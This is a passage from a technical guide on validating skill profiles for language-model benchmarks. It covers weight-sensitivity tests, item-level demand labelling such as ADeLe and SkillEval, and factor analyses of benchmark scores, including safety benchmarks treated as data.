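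A reader who trusted the text would be wrong about the source of half the differences in tool use, although none of this shows which weight is correct.

### A routine sensitivity test

A builder can run the same kind of check on any set of skill scores. *Rank-optimal weighting*, a study of the OECD's index of well-being, makes the general case for one: small changes in weights can cause large shifts in rank, but readers usually don't know how large. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) is about countries, but the arithmetic is the same for models. With the scores in a spreadsheet, the test takes five steps:

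1. Reproduce the published or current scores, to make sure that the spreadsheet uses the same weights and missing-data rules.
2. Leave out one benchmark at a time and recalculate every skill score.
3. Replace each doubtful weight with the lowest and highest values that the raters gave it, and with zero if any rater chose zero.
4. Change the normalization, for example by using win rates instead of Elo ratings.
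5. Move the benchmark results up and down within their margins of error.

After each change, the builder should record which models changed rank and which tasks would go to a different model. A .05 change in a score may not matter if every decision stays the same, but a much smaller change can matter when two models are nearly tied.

For HyDRA's tool-use scores, it is easy to find the point at which neighbouring models change places. The table shows what happens when all three of SWE-Bench Verified's tool-use weights go up or down by the same factor:

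| Current order | When it reverses |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 above GPT-5.4 | Never |
| GPT-5.4 above Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 3% of the current weights |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 above GPT-5.3 Codex | Above 114% of the current weights |
| GPT-5.3 Codex above GPT-5.4 mini | Below 13% of the current weights |

Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.4 is safe because it scores higher on both suites. The order in the second and fourth rows reverses only if the weights are close to zero, so it depends on whether SWE-Bench Verified counts towards tool use at all, not on its exact weight. Haiku's lead over Codex is much more fragile, since raising the hard tier's weight from .608 to .70, and the other two in proportion, would reverse it. Two careful raters could easily differ by that much.

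The benchmark results are just as uncertain. The hard tier of SWE-Bench Verified supplies 41% of the nominal weight on tool use, yet it appears to have only 45 problems, since all its published scores are multiples of 1/45. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 17 of them, and solving one more would have added .23 points to its raw score, which is more than the .14 points by which it trails Haiku. The builder should treat these two models as tied on tool use and choose between them on price or another skill.

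## Checking a profile by labelling every item

A sensitivity test shows how much a weight matters but not whether it is right. One way to check the weights is to have a second rater read each item and label the skills it requires. The builder then adds up the labels and compares the totals with the weights that the first rater gave the whole benchmark.

Labelling every item is more work than rating the benchmark once, but it is often feasible. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so labelling all of them for Topaz's eight skills takes 1,584 short judgements. For a large benchmark, a random sample is enough. If 30% of the items require a skill, the estimate from a sample of 100 will usually fall between 21% and 39%, and the estimate from a sample of 400 between 25% and 35%. If a language model wrote the profile, a different model or a person should label the items, because the same model could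 repeat its mistakes.

### A ten-item example

Suppose a rater reads the description of a small science test and assigns weights of .45 to factual knowledge, .35 to logic and .20 to mathematics. A second rater then gives each item a demand level for each skill, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), based on how much of that skill the item requires.

| Items | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
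| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Replacing every level above 0 with a 1 turns this table into a Q-matrix, which is used in educational testing to show which skills each item requires. Its columns add up to 10 for facts, 6 for logic and 4 for mathematics. Dividing each sum by the total of 20 gives one possible profile. Adding up the original levels instead of the 1s gives another, and counting only the most demanding skill in each item gives a third.

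| Method | Facts | Logic | Mathematics | Distance from the rater's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's weights | .45 | .35 | .20 | – |
| Counting labels | .50 | .30 | .20 | .05 |
| Adding up levels | .25 | .35 | .40 | .20 |
| Most demanding skill | .20 | .40 | .40 | .25 |

The rater's weights are nearly right if a weight means how many items need a skill. If a weight means how much of the skill those items need, mathematics should have twice the weight the rater gave it. So the builder has to decide what the weights mean before using labels to check them.

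Adding up levels also assumes that level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. On some scales, each step up means only a tenth as many people could solve the item. Weighting each label by that rarity would give mathematics .94 of the total and facts almost nothing. Because this choice changes the weights so much, it is better to publish the number of items at each level than only a set of weights.

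Only the labels that separate the models matter for calculating skill scores. For example, if three models all have level 3 in facts and logic but levels 2, 3 and 5 in mathematics, the labels that matter are the level-4 labels for mathematics.

Labels are especially useful for checking skills with a weight of zero, because they cover every item. If such a skill appears in a third of the items, the builder should either give it some weight or explain why it doesn't distinguish between the models.

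### How ADeLe measures demand

The largest published set of demand levels is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. It has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales, or 289,944 ratings in total. The team started from the list of abilities that Tolan and colleagues had used for work tasks and replaced its ones and zeros with levels.

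Eleven of the scales are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any skill:

- Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared in textbooks, tests or online. A model may have memorized a common item.
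- Volume is how long the item would take a competent person. Ten easy additions in one item give a model ten chances to slip, but the mathematics is no more advanced than in one addition.

The team also recorded how hard each item is to guess, as a percentage.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a description and three example items for every level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 could solve an item at level 2, and one in 1,000 an item at level 4. The team tried to apply this rule to every scale, so that level 4 in logic would be about as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. HyDRA's and Topaz's weights have no such common unit.

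GPT-4o rated the items. For each scale, it received the level descriptions and the item, and had to reason step by step before giving a number.

To measure a model's ability on a scale, the team takes the items that make no higher demand on any other scale and plots the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which a fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. It gets 62% of the relevant items right, but that percentage depends on how many of the items are hard. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the estimated ability at 4.3.

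ADeLe's items aren't a random sample of the original benchmarks. The team took up to 500 items per task, 21,996 in total, and then removed over a quarter of them. Most were removed because a model judged them ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, or because two models graded an answer differently. The remaining items are better for measuring abilities, but the levels describe the cleaned version of each benchmark, while leaderboard scores usually come from the original.

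### Sensitivity and specificity

Zhou and colleagues used the levels to ask whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they measure. They used two tests:

- **Sensitivity:** does the benchmark have items across the range of levels of the skill it claims to measure?
- **Specificity:** does it avoid demanding other skills?

The ten-item test would do badly on both if its designer called it a mathematics test. It has no items at levels 1 to 3 in mathematics, so it couldn't distinguish a beginner from someone at level 3. Six of its items also need logic, so a low score might be due to weak logic rather than weak mathematics.

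Several of the 20 benchmarks had similar problems. The Civil Service Examination, a set of 408 questions meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench was meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, but it also made demands on other abilities. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, had too narrow a range of demands to be sensitive. MMLU-Pro had a wide range of demands, but it tested many skills at once.

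The verdict on the three time benchmarks is less certain than the others because ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time. Raters can record that demand only under related scales, such as logical or quantitative reasoning, so the narrow range may be partly due to the missing scale.

Perfect specificity isn't realistic either, because every written item needs some comprehension. The team found very few items that demanded only one ability. A second skill is a problem only if an item demands enough of it to make some models fail.

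In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 12 more benchmarks that people had used to argue that language models can or can't reason. The table shows some of the results for mathematics.

| Benchmark | Usual level of reasoning demand | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| OlymMATH, easy half | 3, with some 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
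| OlymMATH, hard half | 4, with a few 5 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 | 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge, long proofs |

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Judged on one half alone, the model could seem to reason well or hardly at all, depending on the half. The levels explain the drop, since the model's ability lies between the levels of the two halves.

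A profile whose weights add up to 1 would probably look the same for both halves, as Topaz's does for MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

Topaz's profile of MATH-500 gives no weight to factual knowledge, but the levels on the ADeLe scales show that many items require knowing some mathematics as well as reasoning. Topaz's rater may have counted known theorems and formulas as part of mathematical reasoning. If so, the zero weight is fine, but the definition of mathematical reasoning should explicitly include them.

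A harder version of a benchmark sometimes also changes the mix of skills it tests. RIMO, another set of olympiad problems, has one version that requires a number and another that requires the steps of a proof. Models did worse on the proofs, which RIMO attributes to weaker mathematical reasoning. According to the supplement, the proofs require only slightly more reasoning but notably more skill at expressing ideas, and they are graded differently. A builder should therefore rate the two versions separately.

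### How far to trust the labels

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had three people rate 50 items for each scale. The raters discussed any item on which they were two or more levels apart and settled smaller differences by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged .86, ranging from .75 for knowledge of applied science to .94 for verbal expression and knowledge of natural science. The raters' agreement with one another before discussion averaged .83.

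These figures look much better than the ones for HyDRA's human raters, which were between .48 and .63, but they come from a more lenient measure. ADeLe's measure, $r_{WG}$, compares the variance of the ratings of an item, $s^2$, with the variance of ratings picked at random from the scale. For six levels, this is

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(6^2-1)/12} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{2.92}$$

If two raters are one level apart on an item, $s^2$ is .5 and $r_{WG}$ is .83, so they could differ by one level on every item and still reach .83. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used for HyDRA, is stricter because it accounts for how often the raters use each level. The five people who rated ADeLe's items were among the paper's authors, so they knew the scales better than most raters would.

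An error of one level may not matter when the aim is to see whether a benchmark is mostly easy or mostly hard. An error between 0 and 1 matters more, because it changes whether an item counts as needing the skill. A builder who wants to count the items that need a skill could leave out those labelled 1, or check them by hand.

Larger disagreements were rare. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o's rating was at least two levels above the human consensus, but none in which it was at least two levels below. On a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, GPT-4o gave level 4 for knowledge of applied science and the people gave 0, presumably because they saw the topic as natural science. Errors like this make a benchmark look less specific than it is, and could make a builder doubt a correct zero.

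Agreement with the human ratings depends somewhat on the model. DeepSeek-V3 averaged .83, close to GPT-4o, but Llama 3.1 8B did noticeably worse. When the team shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's new and old ratings was .92, so the order had little effect.

### Can demand levels predict success?

If the levels are accurate, they should help predict which items a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models, using only each item's ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. They tested each predictor on items from familiar tasks, and on entire tasks and entire benchmarks left out of its training data.

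The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong, so guessing gives .5.

| Information the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and guessability | .84 | .81 | .75 |
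| The six most useful of these | .81 | .78 | .74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | .73 | .70 | .70 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | .74 | .70 | .64 |
| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | .84 | .79 | .69 |

Predictions based on the levels remain more accurate on new benchmarks than those of the language model trained on the text, which suggests the levels capture something general about the items. Predicting from the levels also takes far less computing power once the items are rated.

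But much of this success comes from knowing how hard an item is. When GPT-4o gave each question a single overall rating from 1 to 5 for how difficult it seemed, that number alone reached .70 on new benchmarks, compared with .75 for all the scales. The results are good evidence that the ratings reflect difficulty, but weaker evidence that they divide it correctly among 18 abilities, as a skill profile requires.

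The six most useful don't look much like Topaz's list. They include logical reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but the two most important are guessability and how well a model has to recognize the limits of its own knowledge. Neither is likely to appear in a router's list of skills. Adding the other 13 improved the AUROC on new benchmarks by less than .01, so a short list can predict nearly as well as a long one, although the best six may be different for other models and benchmarks.

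The team also tried a formula that needs no training. It subtracts each demand from the model's ability, converts the differences into probabilities and averages them together with the chance of guessing correctly. The best version gave more weight to the abilities in which the model fell furthest short, and had an AUROC of .76, compared with .74 for an ordinary average. This small difference suggests that strength in one skill doesn't fully make up for weakness in another, although the weighted sums in Topaz and HyDRA assume that it does.

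### Labelling without levels

A builder who only wants to know which skills an item needs doesn't have to rate 18 levels per item. SkillEval, by Arda and colleagues, labels only the skills needed for 9,523 items from five benchmarks, including GPQA. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed to solve each question, producing 13,276 different phrases. Software then grouped phrases with similar meanings into 100 skills. An item gets a 1 for a skill if any of its phrases falls into that group.

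The resulting Q-matrix is the basis for estimating the abilities of 3,811 models. The probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(f(\alpha_j(\theta_i - d_j) \odot q_j)\big)$$

$\theta_i$ is the model's ability on each of the 100 skills, $d_j$ is the item's difficulty on each skill, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying skill by skill, and $q_j$ is the item's row of ones and zeros. The function $f$ is a small neural network, built so that more ability never lowers the chance of success. If the label for a skill is 0, the model's ability on that skill does not affect the calculation, so a missing label has the same effect as a wrong zero in a profile.

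Three people with engineering degrees checked 780 of the labels by judging whether answering the question required the named skill. The majority accepted 652 (83.6%), with an average kappa of .715 between raters. They saw only skills that had been assigned to the item, so the check measures how many assigned skills were wrong but not how many required skills were missed. To check for missed skills too, a builder could mix in some skills that the labeller left out, without telling the raters which are which.

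Arda and colleagues also trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points. The models' abilities correlated at .96 between runs, averaged over the skills. For IRTNet, another method that finds its own unnamed dimensions, the correlation was about zero, and it rose only to between .10 and .43 after the team rotated the dimensions to match as well as possible. SkillEval is more stable because the labels fix what each dimension means. But all five runs used the same labels and 100 groups, so the test doesn't show whether a second round of labelling would produce the same skills.

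The team also compared each model's estimated abilities with its accuracy on the same skills in items held out of training. The average correlation was .73, which is encouraging, although some of it could arise because certain skills are harder for almost every model.

SkillEval was less accurate than IRTNet at predicting individual answers to unseen items, with an AUROC of .72 compared with .75. IRTNet can use all its dimensions for every item, while SkillEval can use only the labelled skills, so the gap roughly indicates how much the labels leave out. SkillEval was better at predicting scores on whole benchmarks. Its predicted scores on unseen MATH items correlated at .98 with the real scores, compared with .85 for IRTNet.

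*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used more expert help. For mathematics, a language model suggested abilities for each item, the team organized these into a hierarchy, and experts reviewed all of it. The final list has 35 abilities, which cover areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and processes, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model then labelled the items, and experts checked a random 10% of the labels. When they found a systematic error, the team corrected it throughout.

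The team used these labels to estimate 41 models' abilities from their results on three mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500. Predictions for unseen items had an AUROC between .80 and .89 within a benchmark and between .77 and .86 across benchmarks. These figures aren't directly comparable with ADeLe's, which measure how well a predictor separates one model's successes from its failures. When 41 models are tested together, a predictor can raise its AUROC a lot just by using differences in overall strength between models. The team also listed 27 abilities for physics, 58 for chemistry and 12 for computer science.

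Only 19 of the 35 mathematical abilities had more than ten items in all three benchmarks. For 14 of these, the estimates correlated above .5 between every pair of benchmarks. This shows that the estimates carry over from one benchmark to another. But a model that is good at mathematics in general will do well on most of the abilities in every benchmark, so the correlations would be fairly high even if the labels didn't distinguish 35 separate abilities.

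Zhang and colleagues found that abilities with fewer than ten items gave weak or unreliable results. SkillEval may have the same problem, since 36 of its 100 skills have fewer than ten items. This is a good reason to merge rare labels into broader skills before adding them up in a skill profile.

### When a model solves an item another way

Labels describe what an item appears to need, but a model may not solve it the way the rater expects. In one ADeLe item, the public will believe rumours about a celebrity if she says nothing, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The task is to pick which of four statements must then be true. According to Zhou and colleagues, the human raters and GPT-4o both gave the item level 5, the highest, for understanding other minds, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly.

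This could mean that GPT-4o is very good at understanding people. It could also mean that GPT-4o inferred the answer without considering anyone's beliefs or feelings, since the item states what will happen in both cases and the gossip does harm either way. Or GPT-4o could have guessed, with a 25% chance of success, or been trained on the question. Agreement between raters doesn't show which explanation is right, because they can all make the same assumption about how to solve an item.

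ADeLe's scales for atypicality and guessability deal with part of this problem. However, a rater can only estimate how likely an item is to be in a model's training data, and guessability doesn't cover unexpected ways of solving an item. Such methods may be common, since in Kim and colleagues' experiments, grade-school mathematics depended more on several other abilities than on quantitative reasoning.

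A builder can test a doubtful label by changing the item. In the celebrity question, the builder could replace the people and the gossip with letters, giving "if A, then C, and if not A, then also C." If models do just as well on the new version, the original is weak evidence about social understanding and should be relabelled as logic. For a mathematics problem that models may have memorized, changing the numbers can test whether they did. Doing this for every item would take too long, but it is practical for the few that account for most of a disputed weight.

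## Checking a profile against how models perform

Item labels depend on someone's interpretation of the questions. Models' scores allow a separate check on a profile. If two benchmarks need the same skill, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Scores on the two benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks that test other skills.

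Kearns (2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Psychologists call this requirement convergent validity. MATH should also be more closely related to FrontierMath than to a geography quiz, a requirement called discriminant validity. Otherwise, the scores may only show how good a model is at benchmarks in general.

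The second requirement is much harder to meet. Suppose that each benchmark score is exactly the weighted sum of skills in its Topaz profile, that models vary equally in every skill, and that any two skills correlate at $\rho$. The correlation between benchmarks with profiles $w$ and $v$ is then

$$r = \frac{(1-\rho)\,w\cdot v+\rho}{\sqrt{\big((1-\rho)\,w\cdot w+\rho\big)\big((1-\rho)\,v\cdot v+\rho\big)}}$$

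where $w \cdot v$ means multiplying the weights skill by skill and adding up the results.

| Pair of benchmarks | Unrelated skills ($\rho = 0$) | Closely related skills ($\rho = .8$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro | .95 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond | .60 | .96 |
| MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified | .27 | .92 |
| MATH-500 and SearchArena | 0 | .91 |

A builder can easily tell a good profile from a bad one if the skills are unrelated. But if the skills correlate at .8, even two benchmarks with no skill in common should correlate at .91, and a little noise in the scores could hide the differences between pairs of benchmarks.

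The check also needs many models. With Topaz's five models, an observed correlation of .50 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −.68 to .96. With 100 models, the calculated range is .34 to .63, but the actual range is wider because many models are variants of one another.

### The latent factor model

Instead of comparing benchmarks pair by pair, researchers can look for a few dimensions that would explain all the correlations at once. These are latent factors. For a single model, the latent factor model is

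$$x_b = \sum_k L_{b,k}\, f_k + e_b$$

Here $x_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ minus the average across all models, and $f_k$ is the model's level on factor $k$. The loading $L_{b,k}$ is how strongly the score depends on that factor. The last term, $e_b$, is the part of the score that the factors don't explain, including luck and quirks of the benchmark, such as an unusual answer format.

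The loadings look like the weights in a skill profile, but they come from the scores instead of a rater's judgement. They can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Somebody also has to name the factors, based on which benchmarks load on them.

In an exploratory analysis, all the loadings are free to vary. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher sets some of them to zero beforehand and checks whether the factor model still fits. A skill profile can supply these zeros. With enough language models, a builder could fix the 49 loadings that Topaz's rater set to zero and measure how much worse the fit is than when all the loadings are free. A large drop in fit would mean that some of the zeros are wrong.

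In exploratory factor analysis, benchmark scores can suggest how many factors there are, but they don't determine which factors should be called skills. Suppose that logic tests load only on factor 1 and fact tests only on factor 2. A researcher could replace the two factors with their sum and their difference and still predict exactly the same scores. Logic tests would then load equally on both new factors, while fact tests would load positively on the sum and negatively on the difference. For convenience, researchers usually pick the version in which each benchmark loads on as few factors as possible, which makes the factors easier to name.

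### BenchMIRT

In September 2026, Ai2 published BenchMIRT, which applies the same idea to individual items. Like SkillEval, it estimates each model's level on several dimensions and each item's difficulty, but it uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, without skill labels.

Ai2 ran BenchMIRT on the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but BenchMIRT's input didn't include these categories. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it from scratch. The table shows how some of the benchmark scores correlate with each dimension.

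| Benchmark | Intended to test | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | .97 | −.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | .81 | −.12 |
| MATH | Reasoning | .70 | −.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | .32 | −.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | .14 | −.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | .46 | −.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | .85 | −.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −.89 | .21 |

The minus signs in the last column most likely mean that the "safety" dimension is reversed, with high values for unsafe models. A factor's direction is arbitrary, because reversing both its values and its loadings leaves every prediction unchanged. If the dimension weren't reversed, the signs would mean that safer models do worse on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Ai2 counts both benchmarks as aligned with their purpose, but its post doesn't explain the signs.

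The other possibility is that the scores on these tests count successful attacks, so that a low score is good. This fits less well with the rest of the post, where high scores seem to be good throughout. Ai2 describes ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, as fairly saturated because models average 92%, and explains that WMDP rewards models for refusing. If the dimension is upside down, models that are better at MATH tend to be somewhat safer; otherwise they tend to be somewhat less safe.

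BBQ's result doesn't depend on the sign of its correlations. It has practically no correlation with safety but a correlation of .85 with general reasoning, so BBQ and general reasoning share 72% of their variance. A rater who gave BBQ a large weight on safety because it is about social bias would mostly be adding reasoning ability to the safety score.

However, BenchMIRT can't check the finer distinctions in Topaz's profiles, because GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH all fall mainly on its single reasoning dimension. The correlations may also be inflated for some benchmarks, because Ai2 estimated the dimensions from the same results.

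The item-level results show differences that a benchmark's total score hides. WildJailbreak's harmful requests follow the safety dimension, while its harmless ones are closer to general reasoning. Because 89% of the items are harmful requests, the harmless ones hardly affect the total. In HarmBench, ordinary harmful requests and those with added context follow safety, but requests for copyrighted text are closer to general reasoning. A builder who wants a score that reflects only safety could leave out the harmless requests and the copyright requests, or give them their own profiles.

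BenchMIRT also predicted whether a model would answer an unseen item correctly, with 79% accuracy. A baseline that assumes a model does about as well on every item as on the benchmark overall was 70% accurate. A version of BenchMIRT with a single dimension would also learn which items are hard, so the gain isn't evidence that two dimensions are better than one.

Plain benchmark averages ranked models on unseen items slightly better than BenchMIRT did. The models were all released by March 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Ai2 also warns that the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and a collection of six reasoning tests and ten safety tests was quite likely to produce these two dimensions.

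*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, calls them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A profile with a single "safety" skill would average over these differences.

Correlations between total scores can also be misleading. Among the 56 benchmarks compared in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), safety tests often correlate more with capability tests than with other safety tests. For example, CALM, a test of bias, correlates at .57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning test. But for this pair and two similar ones, assuming a separate ability for each benchmark fits the answers to individual items better than assuming a shared one. Total scores can rise together because newer models are better at both tests. BBQ's link with reasoning is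 harder to explain this way, since Ai2 found it with item-level data. However, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues caution that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which researchers developed these methods.

### Eight factors from 44 tasks

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a much more varied set of tests. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, including sentiment analysis, legal questions, summarization and dialogue, and averaged the scores over three prompts for each task. Their analysis produced eight factors, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 suggested names for them based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The table shows five of the factors.

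| Name given afterwards | Some of the tasks and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained entailment and token bias | QNLI .92, RTE .89, BBQ .73, MMLU .64 |
| Document reading, retrieval and summarization | CoQA .88, XSum .86, SQuAD .85 |
| Specialized domain knowledge | BoolQ .84, MedQA .80, GSM8K .46 |
| Faithful summarization and quantitative precision | SQuALITY .78, Math .49, GSM8K .39 |
| Graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning | GPQA .68, TriviaQA .42 |

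BBQ again falls in an unexpected group, alongside QNLI and RTE, which test entailment (whether one piece of text follows from another). The team also found a factor for social and ethical judgement, but BBQ isn't among its main tasks. The entailment factor explains 53% of BBQ's variance. This is the square of BBQ's loading, because the factors are uncorrelated. BBQ's placement agrees with BenchMIRT, although the models, the other tests and the method were all different.

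The factors don't match Topaz's list very well. None of the eight is purely mathematical. The Math task shares a factor with SQuALITY, a summarization dataset, and GSM8K's grade-school problems are split between that factor and domain knowledge. Summarization is split too, because XSum is grouped with reading comprehension. Maimon and colleagues suggest that Math and SQuALITY both need exact wording or numbers. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, so its place among the entailment tests is also odd.

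The factors were stable within this set of models and tasks. When the team removed a random 30% of the models, every factor reappeared, and its direction changed by less than 14 degrees. Removing any single task changed the directions by at most 2.4 degrees. With only six or seven factors, some of the original eight merged or disappeared. Adding a ninth or tenth mostly produced redundant factors.

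Two of the team's tests show what such factors can predict:

- **Scores of a new model.** They ran a model on 12 tasks, estimated its eight factor levels and calculated its scores on the full set. The mean squared error over 20 models was .095, and only one model had an unusually large error.
- **Scores on a new task.** They ran 12 varied models on a task, estimated the task's loadings and predicted the scores of the other 48. For tasks similar to others in the set, the predictions correlated above .85 with the real scores. For unusual tasks, such as bAbI, they were worse.

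The builder of a new benchmark can use the second test to check its profile. This requires running only a dozen models and seeing whether the benchmark's loadings resemble those of benchmarks with similar profiles.

The factors worked less well on newer models. When Maimon and colleagues estimated the factors from 48 earlier models and applied them to 12 newer ones, the error rose from .10 to between .32 and .42. They take this to mean that newer models have shifted in their levels of the same skills. But the larger error could also mean that the skills had started to vary together differently.

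They also compared the factor scores with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of .73 with the Arena rating. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about .86. As with BenchMIRT, separating the skills gave a more detailed picture but didn't help rank the models overall.

### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate without sharing any particular skill. Kearns tried to account for this by including each model's size in the factor model.

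The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tests. Some of the correlations between subtasks could be explained by skills. Two subtasks that involve looking up details in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, correlated at .93, while a sports subtask and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only .11. But the average over all pairs was .64, which suggests a strong common element.

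In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and 15 of the 19 subtasks loaded on it more than on any other factor. Model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

Kearns then made two changes. The new model lets each capability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor gave way to three main ones, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance:

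- simple counting and lookup, with some sentiment
- sarcasm, humour and common-sense judgements about causes
- keeping track of several steps, which mostly the largest models could do

Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size, but the thesis's results make this doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from .64 to .48. Part of the remaining correlation may come from the amount or quality of training, which the number of parameters doesn't measure.

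To test prediction, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, trained each method on the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask, and used it to predict the highest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Five factors, with model size | 1.16 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Principal components resemble factors but don't include a separate error term for each benchmark. The factors did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = .637$), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask on the timing of events. In the table, capabilities estimated from other tests by either method predict performance on a new test much better than model size alone.

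A builder can therefore check whether a correlation remains among models of similar size before treating it as evidence of a shared skill. Removing near-copies of the same model also helps. In a study that Kearns describes, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reduced a set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove near-copies.

### Are the named skills really separate?

ADeLe has 18 scales and Topaz has eight skills, but analyses of scores often find only a few factors. The ADeLe Team argue that the small number reflects a weakness of factor analysis, not evidence that models have only a few abilities.

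They first point out that an ability produces no factor if nearly all models have it or nearly all lack it, however important it is. In the earlier example of a test on which every model reads perfectly, a factor analysis would not detect reading, although every item requires it. The set of models also changes every few months, so the factors can change with it. They also point out that most analyses use a narrow range of benchmarks. One study found three factors, another found one general factor, and an analysis by Epoch AI, mainly of reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, found two.

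The team add that it is inconsistent to say both that models have one to three abilities and that they are "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some tasks and bad at others. This argument is weaker, because a factor model's error term allows for strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, leaving about a third for other differences between models.

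The case for factor analysis is that naming two skills doesn't show that they are separate. If every model that is better at logic is also better at mathematics, scores can't support a claim that a model is strong in one and weak in the other. Even perfect agreement among raters on which items need which skill only shows that people can distinguish the skills.

Ilić and Gignac's study comes closest to testing a whole set of profiles. They used task descriptions to assign benchmarks to abilities from theories of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Topaz's rater did much the same, but with graded weights. Ilić and Gignac could not find a statistical model with these abilities that fit the scores acceptably. A model with one general factor and a second factor for reading, writing and domain knowledge did fit.

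Which argument matters more depends on the purpose. When choosing among existing models, two skills whose scores always rise and fall together can be merged with little loss, because the same model will be best at both. HyDRA's code generation and debugging scores are probably an example, since they rank five models in the same order. It is safer to keep such skills separate when describing what a benchmark tests or predicting how an unusual new model will perform. A model trained almost entirely on mathematics, for example, could break a correlation that held for every earlier model.

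A builder can also test named skills against unnamed factors directly. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) has a useful design for this, with the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. It fits models with one to ten unnamed dimensions, and another in which ordinary, contextual and copyright items each have their own named factor. It then compares how well they predict answers left out of the fitting. For a skill profile, the same design would compare three versions:

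1. a single general factor
2. one factor for each named skill, with loadings only where the profile has weight
3. the same number of factors, with all the loadings free

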